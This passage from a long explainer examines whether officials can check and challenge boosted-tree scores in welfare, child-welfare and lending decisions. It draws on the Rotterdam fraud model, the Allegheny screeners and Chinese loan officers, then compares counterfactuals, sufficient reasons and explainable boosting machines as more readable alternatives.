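| Little openness | Recipients didn't know that a model had selected them | No, the city had to tell them |
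| Late or missing complaints | People who depended on the benefit were reluctant to complain, and found a score hard to dispute | Partly |
| Poor feedback | Clearing someone didn't stop the model from selecting them again | No, the city had to change the process |

They conclude that explanations could reasonably mitigate only two of the five. They don't name the two, but their discussion suggests they mean misread results and complaints.

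Even there, the help would have been limited. Staff could have plotted only a small fraction of the feature pairs, and the counterfactuals the researchers tried on this model changed as many as 70 features.

For complaints, Buszydlik and colleagues suggest telling people what would lower their score, such as keeping appointments. This might make recipients feel more able to object, but someone who was wrongly selected needs an official to correct or discount the record.

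The last hazard best shows why explanations aren't enough. The law allows a re-examination at most once every two years, so someone who stayed at the top of the list could be examined that often, three times as often as under random selection. Being cleared would change few of the features, so the score would stay high, and an accurate explanation would give much the same reasons each time. A rule exempting people for several years after they are cleared would solve this, and an official could apply it without knowing anything about the model. The city exempted some people it had recently investigated, but it examined others more than once while the model was in use.

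An interpretable model would not have removed these hazards either. Buszydlik and colleagues argue that with 315 features, even a simple logistic regression would be inscrutable, especially to recipients. Its 315 weights would be far easier to read than 500 trees, but too many to keep in mind. More importantly, an official who could see exactly how much "copes poorly with pressure" added to a woman's score still wouldn't know whether the caseworker had judged her fairly, and she still wouldn't know that a model had selected her.

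The researchers used public documents to describe how harm could have arisen and didn't count how often it did, so the figure of two in five shouldn't be taken as a measurement. Another team might divide the hazards differently or consider some much more serious than others. Buszydlik and colleagues accept that explanations might also help with poor data by drawing attention to a questionable feature. But although Rotterdam had a ranking of all 315 features, it was outside criticism and the city's own bias checks that led it to stop using the model.

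### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Officials elsewhere have caught wrong scores without any explanation of them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A tool gave them a risk score for each report, and they had to decide whether to follow it. The tool was a regression model, not a boosted-tree model, but an official with a boosted-tree score has a similar task.

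A technical fault made the software miscalculate some inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the score the tool should have shown and compared both scores with the screeners' decisions.

The screeners' decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, so they had not simply ignored it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

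The screeners could do this because they heard what the caller reported and could look up the family's records. A low score for a family with a worrying history would look odd to them. They didn't have to know that the software had a fault, or which input was wrong.

This evidence is encouraging because it comes from officials making real decisions, but it covers only one kind of error. As in the wrong-data case of the British trial, people could compare what the tool gave them with other information. The study doesn't show that screeners would notice a bad pattern that a model had learned from correct data. The researchers also compared decisions with corrected scores, which are only estimates of the risk to a child.

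### Loan officers with the last word

The best recent evidence about boosted trees comes from *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which studies small-business loans from a lender in Zhejiang, China. The lender let an AI system make all its decisions from 2021, but brought loan officers back in mid-2023 because a legal cap on interest rates was causing the system to reject too many applicants.

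The system uses XGBoost and other machine-learning methods, with more than 20,000 variables. It recommends whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, and makes the final decision. The study covers 18,490 loans approved in 2024.

The officers often overruled the system, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. On average, they also lent more than it suggested (about 162,000 yuan against 127,000) and charged less interest (14.5% against 18.2%).

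The researchers estimate that the officers' decisions reduced the lender's profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent, compared with following the system's recommendations. The officers did better than the system on 52% of the loans, but some of their decisions turned out very badly, which pulled the average down. Excluding the most extreme 1% of results at each end, the worst was 27% of the loan below the system's and the best was 11% above it.

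Chen and colleagues then looked at when officers did better or worse. They had the officers' written comments, the time of each decision and some facts about the officers.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's effect on profit, as a percentage of the amount lent |
| --- | --- |
| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | +0.9 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | +0.6 |
| Long comment | +0.5 |
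| Half hour before dinner | −0.4 |
| Last working hour on Friday | −0.6 |
| Officer has little experience of the borrower's industry | −0.7 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in the number of loans approved | −0.7 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | −1.1 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | −1.4 |

The officers added most when they found information that the system lacked or couldn't interpret. One noted that an applicant with a pending court case was the plaintiff, so the case was less worrying than it looked. Such information was mostly more useful when the officer was overriding a recommended refusal. The officers did worse when they were tired or rushed, when a case was complicated, or when they had a reason to be generous.

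In July 2024 the lender began assessing its officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on loans approved over the previous 12 months. After that, outside information improved their decisions more, and shared origins no longer had a clear effect. Pressure to keep up with colleagues did as much harm as before, while complicated cases and tiredness did more harm than before. Chen and colleagues think taking more care over each loan demanded more mental effort.

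The estimated loss of 0.5% doesn't show what would have happened if officers had followed the system. For an application that the system would have refused, the comparison assumes that the lender made the loan anyway, at the system's suggested amount and interest rate. It also assumes that borrowers would have accepted the higher rate. The researchers tried a different interest rate for these loans and found much the same pattern of when officers did well or badly.

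The study also leaves out every application that an officer refused, so it can't show how often officers caught a bad loan that the system had approved. The circumstances in the table weren't randomly assigned, so borrowers with family support may differ from others in ways that affect profit. Profit is also a poor measure of whether an applicant got a fair decision, since a borrower who paid 14.5% instead of 18.2% because an officer overruled the system probably didn't object.

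### Information, time, authority and feedback

Chen and colleagues didn't study explanations, and the hotline screeners had none, so neither case shows whether explanations would have helped. But together with Rotterdam, these cases suggest what an official needs before an explanation can help much.

The most important factor is probably access to information that the model doesn't have. Participants in the loan experiments had little of it, but the hotline screeners had information from the call and the Chinese loan officers had information from the meeting. Rotterdam's investigators also had a meeting, but only after the city had acted on the score.

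Officials also need time to use the information. Rotterdam's selection team could have spent half an hour on each of the top 1,000 people on the list, checking for obvious errors and good reasons for missed appointments. This would have taken one person 500 hours, or about three months. It might well have saved the city time overall if it had spared even a hundred people a home visit or a demand for bank statements.

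Officials must be able to overrule a wrong score before it has consequences. A loan officer who corrects applicant A's record can still approve the loan. An investigator in Rotterdam could conclude that a recipient had done nothing wrong, but only after the recipient had gone through the investigation.

Feedback is hardest to arrange for lenders, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Rotterdam was better placed because every investigation ended with a finding, and random checks gave the city a standard of comparison. It could have told its selection team each year how many of the people chosen by the model had done nothing wrong, and which features they had in common. Investigators who didn't know how the city had selected someone could not have noticed these patterns, but the city could have matched its selection records with the findings without revealing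 any scores before an interview.

An explanation could save an official time by pointing to the records worth checking, if the official has access to the file and time to open it. Otherwise, it would only give the official a reason to believe the score.

The comparison is rough because the three organisations differed in far more than these four respects. The Chinese study comes closest to separating the effects of the four. In that study, the circumstances that made cases complicated or officers tired explained more of the variation in profit than the outside information did. A lender that gives its officers better information but too many files may therefore see little improvement.

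### Does human oversight excuse bad tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies worsen the problem by making flawed tools seem acceptable. An agency can point to the official who has the final say and, when something goes wrong, blame that official for a tool someone else chose.

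In its register entry, Rotterdam described the risk of bias as limited because the model only determined who received an invitation, and an income consultant decided about the benefit. But the bias was in the invitations. If the model flags migrant mothers too often, the consultant will investigate too many of them, even if each decision about the benefit is fair.

The city used the same reasoning for the planned successor. In its risk assessment, it checked for three warning signs: a model that is hard to explain, a risk of unjust treatment, and automatic legal consequences for the citizen. It found the first two but ruled out the third because an official always carries out the re-examination. The city made this judgment before anyone had tested whether officials could correct the model's mistakes.

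One reply to Green is that his claim about people's abilities is too sweeping. The Allegheny screeners resisted wrong scores, and the Chinese loan officers improved on the system's terms in about half their loans. These cases count against the claim that oversight never works, but they don't justify a policy that assumes it will. Both groups had information from outside the model and could act before the decision took effect, and a policy that only requires "a human in the loop" doesn't guarantee either condition.

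Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which agencies must justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. He doesn't propose removing officials, so the objection that removing them would leave people worse off doesn't apply to him. If applicant A's missed payment is a clerical error, for example, somebody must have the power to correct it, however poor officials may be at judging scores in general.

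Institutions can fail too. Rotterdam had privacy officers, an internal audit unit and a bias test, yet the model still ran for several years. The court of audit reported only in 2021, about four years after the project began. But when the institutions did act, they dealt with the model itself, whereas an official reviewing single cases can only take names off the list, which doesn't change how the model ranks everyone else.

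Green's argument seems strongest for systems that select people for investigation, where officials usually get involved after the score has had its effect. It is weaker for lending, where a loan officer can check a record before refusing anyone. Agencies and lenders could both test their oversight by recording each time an official overrules a score and checking how often the official was right. For people whom officials remove from an investigation list, this would mean investigating a small random sample anyway, which is uncomfortable because an official has just judged them innocent.

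## Can counterfactuals and sufficient reasons do what attributions cannot?

An attribution divides a score among the input features, but people often want to know about the decision. A counterfactual shows what would have changed it, and a sufficient reason identifies facts that were enough to produce it. Both take into account the threshold as well as the trees, so they can be exactly right where an attribution misleads.

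### What would have got applicant A the loan

A counterfactual describes the smallest change to someone's file that would have led to a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell popularised the idea in 2018. In *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, Parmentier and Vidal (2021) give the example of an applicant who is told they would need an annual revenue of $40,000 instead of $30,000 to get a loan.

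For applicant A, we can change one fact at a time, run the three-tree model again and compare the new score with the one we would get by subtracting that fact's Shapley value. The Shapley values here come from comparing A with applicant B.

| Change to A | Score after subtracting the attribution | Actual score | Actual decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No missed payment | 0.1 − 1.6 = −1.5 | −1.9 | lend |
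| Credit use of 70% or less | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | −1.2 | lend |
| Two years or more at address | 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3 | −0.3 | refuse |

Only in the middle row does subtraction get the decision wrong, because the threshold of −1.0 lies between the two scores.

The gap of 0.4 in the first two rows is half of the interaction in tree 2. The Shapley formula gives each of the two features half of the interaction, but changing either feature removes all of it. Time at address doesn't interact with any other feature, so subtraction works for it.

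Subtracting an attribution from a score can also overstate the effect of a change. Suppose a different model adds 1.2 for anyone with a missed payment or high credit use, and nothing extra for having both. Somebody with both would get an attribution of 0.6 for each when compared with somebody who has neither. But paying down the card would leave their score unchanged rather than lower it by 0.6, because the missed payment alone adds the full 1.2.

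### Searching a model that moves in steps

In a model with eight kinds of applicant, every change can easily be tried. Larger models need a search method. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell used gradient descent, which measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each input and moves in the most promising direction. This doesn't suit trees, because their scores change in steps. A's score is the same at 80% credit use as at 79% or 71%, then drops by 1.3 at 70%, so gradient descent would find no slope at 80%.

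Some researchers get around this with heuristics, search methods that don't guarantee the best answer. Parmentier and Vidal describe one by Lucic and colleagues that replaces each sharp cut-off with a smooth curve so that gradients can be used, though only on an approximation of the model. Another heuristic, Tolomei and colleagues' "feature tweaking", tries alternative paths through each tree to find one that changes the overall decision.

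Exact methods use the steps. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, point out that a model treats all values of a feature between two neighbouring cut-offs the same, so the search only has to choose an interval for each feature. There are still far too many combinations to list. If the 4,500 possible cut-offs in Rotterdam's model were spread evenly over its 315 features, each feature would have about 15 intervals, and the number of combinations would have 371 digits.

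Parmentier and Vidal turn the search into an optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The software picks one leaf in each tree so that the leaf values add up to a score that gives the desired decision, and a single person could reach all the chosen leaves. For example, it can't combine the +0.8 in tree 1, which requires a missed payment, with the +0.2 in tree 2, which requires none. Among the permitted combinations, it looks for the one that requires the smallest change to the person's file. It saves time by skipping groups of combinations once it has proved that none of them can beat the best answer so far.

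They tested this on eight datasets, using random forests of 100 trees with up to five questions on each path. The exact search took between half a second and three seconds on average. Feature tweaking was mostly slower and found no answer on two of the datasets. On the other six, its suggested changes were between 1.4 and 31.7 times as large as necessary, including 4.8 and 10.2 times on the two credit datasets. If A needs to repay €500, a suggestion 4.8 times as large would be to repay €2,400.

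Khouna and colleagues add that such errors can fall unevenly, so that one applicant gets nearly the easiest advice possible and another gets much harder advice for no good reason. Their tests included XGBoost models. In 2,500 searches for each type of model, two exact methods each proved within 15 minutes that they had found the smallest change in more than 99% of cases. This is a good reason to prefer exact methods for letters to applicants. But none of the datasets had more than 57 features, so the results don't show that the search would be as fast on a model with 315.

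### Changes a person can make

The smallest change may be one that the person can't make, so researchers add two kinds of restriction. Actionability restrictions rule out changes that are impossible for this person, such as becoming younger. Plausibility restrictions rule out files that hardly any real person would have, such as that of a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job.

An official or modeller can write down many of the actionability restrictions directly. For plausibility, Parmentier and Vidal use an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random. Unusual cases tend to end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones. The search accepts only files that take enough splits to isolate, with the limit set to exclude the most unusual 10% of past cases.

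Without this restriction, none of the answers they tested for credit-card customers were plausible, and only 25% of those for German loan applicants were. With it, all the answers were plausible, but the average size of the change for credit-card customers rose from 0.03 to 0.56 on the researchers' scale. Khouna and colleagues used data from the same two sources and got much higher shares of plausible answers without the restriction, 70% and 68%. The share evidently depends on details such as how the researchers measure the size of a change, so a lender should impose the restriction instead of hoping for plausible answers without it.

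Somebody also has to decide how to compare changes in different features, such as whether it is harder to cut credit use by ten percentage points or to stay another year at the same address. The software needs this comparison as a number, and a different number can produce different advice.

Applicant A has two minimal counterfactuals, one for each change that leads to a loan. If the purpose is recourse, the lender should treat the payment record as fixed, which leaves only credit use. A larger model may have many more counterfactuals. Parmentier and Vidal suggest finding them one at a time, by excluding each one found and searching again. An official could then discuss several with the applicant, who has better information than the software about which are realistic.

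A short counterfactual may not exist. Buszydlik and colleagues found counterfactuals for Rotterdam's fraud model that changed up to 70 features, but these came from one method, and an exact search for the fewest changes might find shorter ones. Rotterdam also had no fixed threshold like the lender's, so whether a lower score would have kept someone off the list depended on everyone else's scores.

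Good advice can go out of date. Suppose A repays exactly the €500 needed to bring credit use down to 70%. One euro of interest would push credit use back over the cut-off. If the lender has retrained its model by the time A reapplies, and tree 2 now splits at 65%, A's score will return to 0.1 and the lender will refuse A again. The lender could also have lowered its threshold. These changes are hypothetical, but retraining is routine, and Buszydlik and colleagues note that Rotterdam retrained its model periodically.

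The official could suggest repaying €1,000, which would bring credit use down to 60% and leave some margin. More firmly, the lender could promise to judge A by the old model for, say, six months, and bear any losses if that model turned out to be too generous. Without such a promise, the letter should say that A *would have* got the loan, not that A will get it next time.

### Facts that guarantee a refusal

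A sufficient reason, also called an "abductive explanation", is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, with no fact that could be dropped without losing that guarantee. To test whether a set of facts guarantees the decision for applicant A, we hold those facts fixed, give every other feature the value most favourable to A, and check whether the score stays above −1.0.

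| Facts held fixed | Lowest possible score | Refusal guaranteed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed payment, high credit use, recent move | 0.1 | yes |
| Missed payment, high credit use | −0.3 | yes |
| Missed payment, recent move | −1.2 | no |
| High credit use, recent move | −1.9 | no |

The missed payment and high credit use together are therefore the only sufficient reason for A's refusal. Time at address is irrelevant to the refusal, even though it has an attribution of 0.4.

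A person can have several sufficient reasons. Applicant B, who got the loan, has two. Having no missed payment guarantees a loan by itself, since the worst possible score is then −1.9. Low credit use alone also guarantees a loan, with a worst possible score of −1.2.

*Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026) explains that every sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every counterfactual, meaning each set of features that could change the outcome. Otherwise, someone could change the outcome while keeping all the facts that supposedly guarantee it. Changing either the missed payment or the credit use would get A the loan, so A's sufficient reason must include both. B would lose the loan only if both features changed, so either one alone is a sufficient reason for B's approval.

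Strictly, a sufficient reason fixes exact values, so A's would be "credit use of 80%". *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) proposes widening each value to the largest range that keeps the guarantee, which here gives "credit use above 70%". The range is more useful to an official checking the file.

A sufficient reason guarantees the decision but not the estimated risk. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that such a reason counts as correct if it fixes the predicted class. With a missed payment and high credit use, A's probability of default could be 42.6% or 52.5%, depending on time at address. The lender refuses in both cases, but the difference could matter to an official who is considering an exception.

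A sufficient reason must guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, even in combinations that no real person has. It may therefore have to list facts that make no difference among actual applicants. Accepting less than a full guarantee can shorten the list. For instance, if the reason lists only a missed payment, refusal follows for two of the four kinds of applicant who have one, and for 40% of the lender's past borrowers who had one.

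### How solvers find sufficient reasons

The usual method for finding a sufficient reason starts with all of a person's features and tests them one at a time. The software drops a feature if the remaining ones still guarantee the decision, and otherwise keeps it. The order of testing can change the result. For applicant B, the reason is low credit use if the software tests the payment record first, and the clean payment record if it tests credit use first. Removing any feature from the final list would make the decision uncertain, but a different list might be shorter.

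Checking whether the fixed facts make the decision certain is hard. A shortcut is to take the leaf in each tree that most favours a different decision, given those facts, and add up the leaf values. Izza and colleagues use such a sum in a small XGBoost model that assigns iris flowers to one of three species. For one flower, a petal length of 1.4 fixes the score for setosa at 0.72. The other two species can reach at most 0.64 and −0.42, whatever its other three measurements are, so petal length alone is a sufficient reason for classifying the flower as setosa.

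The shortcut can be too cautious, because the leaves it picks may contradict each other. Suppose one tree subtracts 1 if credit use is 50% or less and another subtracts 1 if it is above 50%. Everyone loses 1, but adding the lowest leaf of each tree gives −2. *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees* (Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, 2023) accepts this limitation in exchange for speed. Its "tree-specific explanations" still guarantee the decision but may include facts that aren't needed. CRIL, a French computer science laboratory whose software offers the method, describes these explanations as much easier to compute than sufficient reasons.

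Exact solvers rule out the contradictions. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) translates the trees into logical rules, with the leaf values as weights. A solver then looks among all possible people who share the fixed facts for the one closest to getting the opposite decision. If even that person gets the same decision, the facts are sufficient.

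Sufficient reasons are much easier to find when a lender constrains the direction of every feature. If more missed payments or higher credit use can never lower the risk score, the most favourable value of each free feature is known in advance. The software can set all the free features to those values and run the model once. With 315 features, finding a sufficient reason would take about 315 runs, which is very little computation.

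Sufficient reasons vary a good deal in length. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, the average sufficient reason used 5.6 of 12 features for a census-based income model, but only 1.7 of 21 for a thyroid model. Both were random forests, so neither shows how long the reasons would be for a particular boosted-tree model. But the same fractions of Rotterdam's 315 features would be about 147 and 25. An official could work with 25 facts if they had to, but a list of 147 would be of little use, even with a guarantee that those facts were sufficient.

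Running times also vary. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) cites experiments on random forests in which a solver was quite efficient, although the problem is hard in theory. But Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, report that the leading method for boosted trees took more than 3,000 seconds on average to explain a model's reading of one image of a handwritten digit. Credit and benefit files have fewer features than images have pixels, but an agency would have to test its own model before promising an explanation for every case.

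### Why many small trees are hard to explain

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines how the worst-case difficulty of computing explanations depends on a model's structure. For a single tree, a computer can quickly check whether a set of facts is sufficient to guarantee the outcome, or find the fewest features whose change could alter it. For a combination of many trees, no known method solves either problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard even for one tree, and harder for many.

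Bassan and colleagues prove that the problems remain hard even if every tree stays below a fixed size, because the difficulty comes from combining the trees. Using fewer trees does help, since their methods take time roughly proportional to *m* to the power *k*, where *k* is the number of trees and *m* is the number of leaves in each. The three-tree model has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations of leaves, of which eight are possible. With 500 trees of ten leaves each, the number of combinations is 1 followed by 500 zeros.

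TreeSHAP computes Shapley values in a fraction of a second because it explains the log-odds, which are a sum, so it can treat each tree separately. Shapley values are still on the list of hard problems because Bassan and colleagues consider the final decision, which depends on whether the sum crosses the threshold, and no single tree determines that. The fast calculation therefore works only for the log-odds, and explaining those is less useful to someone the lender has refused than explaining the decision.

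These are worst-case results, and the exact searches by Khouna and colleagues succeeded in nearly every case they tried. A lender's software may still work for applicant A, but the results mean that the lender can't count on an answer in reasonable time for every model and every applicant, so it needs a fallback such as tree-specific explanations.

Bassan and colleagues advise modellers who care about explanations to use fewer, deeper trees. That would save computing time, but it might not help officials, because deep trees allow more features to interact and an explanation computed in a second can still be too long to read.

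### Using them to review a decision

A counterfactual is the best of these explanations for an applicant who accepts the facts and wants a different result next time. It shows what would have changed the outcome, which is the third of the five questions an official should be able to answer. It is also the kind of "what if" statement the EU's top court said could be enough. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, counterfactuals also reduced people's mental effort when the model was right.

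A sufficient reason is more useful to a reviewer. Once a loan officer has confirmed the missed payment and the high credit use, they can stop checking, because no error elsewhere in A's file could have caused the refusal. They couldn't stop there with an attribution, since many small errors could together push a score across the threshold. If one of the two facts is wrong, the officer still has to run the model again, because A's file might contain a second sufficient reason for refusal.

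The reviewer can also compare a sufficient reason with the lender's policy. A credit manager can defend or reject a rule such as "Anyone with a missed payment and credit use above 70% is refused." If the sufficient reason includes a fact that the lender isn't allowed to use, the reviewer has found a serious problem. Finding no such fact doesn't rule the problem out, because one may appear in another sufficient reason.

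Neither a counterfactual nor a sufficient reason shows how far each input moved the score, so attributions are still useful. Neither can show whether the model is right about people like A, because both depend only on the model, the threshold and A's file. A sufficient reason might make a mistake harder to see, because it closely resembles the exact rule that made people in the British trial less likely to notice faulty logic.

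## Would a simpler model be easier to explain and challenge?

The explanation methods covered so far are meant to extract useful information from a model that nobody can read. A lender or benefits agency could instead build a model that people can read. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they should do this whenever a decision can seriously harm someone.

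### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist, calls it a myth that accurate models have to be hard to understand. When the data are tables of meaningful features, she writes, boosted trees and neural networks often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. In her own work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more from being able to read the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

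She also argues that explanations of complex models can't be fully faithful. A perfectly faithful explanation would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, an official can't tell whether the case in front of them is in the other 10%. This objection is strong against methods such as LIME, which only approximate the model, but weaker against exact Shapley values or sufficient reasons, which are true but very incomplete statements about the model.

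Rudin also objects that it is hard to account for outside information when you can't read the model. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but she suspects that many don't know the tool leaves it out, which they would see if they could read the model.

Complicated tools also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of people will have at least one error in their file. At the same rate, the figure would be 96% for a model with 315 features and 14% for one with 15. This is a reason to use fewer features, and a boosted-tree model with 15 features would benefit just as much as a simpler model.

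Rudin reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and complains that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

If a simpler model is less accurate, it will refuse more people who would have repaid and flag more honest claimants. Rudin's main response is that officials rarely have to choose between simplicity and accuracy, a claim researchers can test.

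### One curve per feature

The explainable boosting machine is the most relevant alternative because it uses boosting but keeps the result readable. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) attributes it to Microsoft Research, and Räz's *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services* (2025) traces the method to a 2013 paper by Lou and colleagues.

Training works like ordinary boosting, except that each tree may use only one feature, and training cycles through the features in turn. For the invented lender, the first tree can use only missed payments. Its leaf values are the same 1.6 and −0.8 as in the original first tree, but with a learning rate of 0.01, the model adds only 0.016 or −0.008. The second tree can use only credit use and the third only time at address, and then the cycle returns to missed payments. This continues for many rounds, often thousands.

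The steps are so small that the order of the features hardly matters. If two features carry the same information, as missed rent and postcode did in the earlier example, each gets about half of the effect. In an ordinary boosted-tree model, a tie-break could assign the whole effect to one of them.

The software then adds together all the trees that use the same feature. Suppose one tree adds 0.1 for credit use above 50% and another adds 0.2 for credit use above 70%. Together they add 0 for credit use up to 50%, 0.1 between 50% and 70%, and 0.3 above 70%. Ten thousand trees that use the same feature would still add up to a single curve, so the reader can ignore the number of trees.

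Next, the software keeps the curves fixed and estimates how much each pair of features could reduce the remaining error. It trains trees on the most useful pairs, again taking them in turn, and each pair becomes a table. The modeller decides how many pairs to allow. Räz allowed 30 of the 1,596 possible pairs among 57 features. More pairs would have made the model more accurate, but he kept the number low so that people could read the model.

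The three-tree model has only one interacting pair, so we can rewrite it exactly in this form.

| Part of the model | Adds to the log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| Start: no missed payment, credit use of 70% or less, two years or more at address | −2.8 |
| Missed payment | +1.2 |
| Credit use above 70% | +0.5 |
| Both a missed payment and credit use above 70% | +0.8 |
| Under two years at address | +0.4 |

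Every line applies to Applicant A, for a total of 0.1, and all eight kinds of applicant keep their original scores. The interaction has its own line, so nobody has to divide it between two features, and a loan officer can see how paying down the card would change the score.

The numbers can still be presented in different ways. The software could centre the missed-payment curve to average zero over the 1,500 past borrowers. A's missed payment would then show as +0.8 and a clean record as −0.4. The difference is 1.2 either way. An official who can see the whole curve can compare A with anyone by subtraction, whereas a Shapley chart gives only the comparison that somebody chose in advance.

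### Scorecards, shallow trees and deep trees

Points scorecards are an older kind of readable model. Multiplying the table above by ten gives 12 points for a missed payment, 5 for high credit use, 8 more for having both, and 4 for a recent move. The lender refuses anyone with more than 18 points, and A has 29. A traditional scorecard usually has a few broad bands for each feature and no points for pairs of features, whereas a curve in an explainable boosting machine can have hundreds of steps.

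Without the line for having both a missed payment and high credit use, a scorecard couldn't reproduce the lender's risk estimates, because it would have to give high credit use the same points for everybody. But it could reproduce all eight decisions, for example by giving ten points for each of the two factors and refusing anyone with more than 15.

Some researchers use complex models to find what a simple one misses. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes a method that uses boosting to find useful combinations of features and then adds them to a logistic regression. Ideally, the method would find the missing line for this lender.

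Gadzinski and Castello (2022), in *Combining white box models, black box machines and human interventions*, did something similar for short-term loans in the UK. They began with a "fast and frugal tree", a list of questions, any of which can settle the decision. They then used neural networks to find relationships the tree had missed, and chose new branches by hand, adding at most one per question. They report that this made the tree significantly more accurate.

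Our lender's decisions fit into a tree of this kind. The lender approves any applicant with no missed payment, and approves an applicant with one only if their credit use is 70% or less. The tree gives the right decision for all eight kinds of applicant, but it doesn't estimate anyone's risk.

Keeping ordinary boosted trees shallow also helps, up to a point. If each tree has only two leaves, the model produces one curve per feature, as Friedman noted. With two levels of questions, each tree can introduce two pairs of interacting features, so 500 trees could contain 1,000 pairs without anyone having decided which are worth including.

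Deeper trees don't fit the form. Suppose the lender adds a fourth tree that gives 0.6 to anyone with a missed payment, high credit use and a recent move. An explainable boosting machine with three curves and all three pair tables has only seven numbers that can vary independently, but it has to match eight scores, one for each kind of applicant. The closest fit, counting each kind equally, would be off by 0.075 for each kind.

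That error is small, but a model like Rotterdam's has 500 trees, each of which can combine up to nine features. An agency can't translate such a model into readable curves. It has to train a new model on the same records, which will give some people different scores.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Räz compared readable and complex models using Swiss records of more than a million jobseekers. The models predicted who would receive unemployment benefits in each of the first 12 months. Each model trained on one year's records and made predictions for the next. The table uses the FinRegLab study's measure of accuracy, the chance of ranking a random pair of people correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

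| Model | Average for 2015–2018 | 2019 (final test) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.765 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | 0.753 | 0.744 |
| Logistic regression | 0.749 | 0.759 |

In the final test, the explainable boosting machine scored 0.0026 lower than XGBoost. This means that out of 10,000 pairs of jobseekers, each with one person who became long-term unemployed and one who didn't, XGBoost would rank 26 more pairs correctly. In the earlier years, the difference was about 75 pairs, which is about as much as XGBoost's own performance fell between 2018 and 2019.

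Räz concludes that Rudin isn't entirely right, because the best complex model always performed slightly better than the simpler ones. But a gap this small seems acceptable in exchange for a model that a caseworker can explain. The gap could still be larger for some groups than it is on average, and the study can't rule this out because it examined errors by age only for the explainable boosting machine. Räz also warns that some records may contain information entered after the outcome was known, which would make all the models look better than they are.

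Even a readable model may need further work. Five of the curves had sharp jumps that an expert in the field judged to be artefacts. Someone whose previous income fell on one of these spikes would get a higher risk score for no defensible reason. Räz smoothed the curves, which modestly reduced accuracy. The smoothed curve for income rises up to about 4,000 francs, falls until about 6,000 and then rises again, so a caseworker could at least describe it and ask why it has that shape. A model with 500 trees could contain the same kind of spike, but it would be much harder to find.

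Dropping a third of the 57 features also had only a small effect, and a model with just five still scored almost 0.74.

Using a simpler model seems to reduce predictive performance more in credit scoring, at least when that model is a traditional one. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues, in which combinations of models gained three to five percentage points on the same measure. XGBoost's lead over logistic regression in the FinRegLab study was similar, at 5.1 points, though the XGBoost model also had many more features. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) lists several more credit studies in which boosted trees were among the best methods.

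These gaps are large enough to matter to applicants. A five-point gap means ranking 500 more pairs correctly out of 10,000. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* describes explainable boosting machines as about as accurate as XGBoost. If that holds for a lender's own records, the lender could get most of the extra accuracy from a model people can read. Checking this should take little computing time. Räz trained four of these models in about 20 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

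### A credit score that people can add up

SCHUFA, the German agency that once refused to disclose how it weighted people's data, now has a score that people can calculate themselves. The new score launched on 17 March 2026 and uses twelve criteria in place of about 250 pieces of data, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*.

In March 2026, about a quarter of the companies that had used SCHUFA's older industry scores were using the new score. SCHUFA expects this to reach about half by the end of 2026 and is giving companies until the end of 2028 to switch, because banks generally need their supervisor's approval. A loan officer who wants to explain a SCHUFA score therefore has to know which version the bank received.

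Each criterion gives a number of points, and SCHUFA says people can add them up to get their score, which runs from 100 to 999. It has published the ranges, including these three.

| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCHUFA on payment defaults | 100 (a default, since settled) | 264 (no default) |
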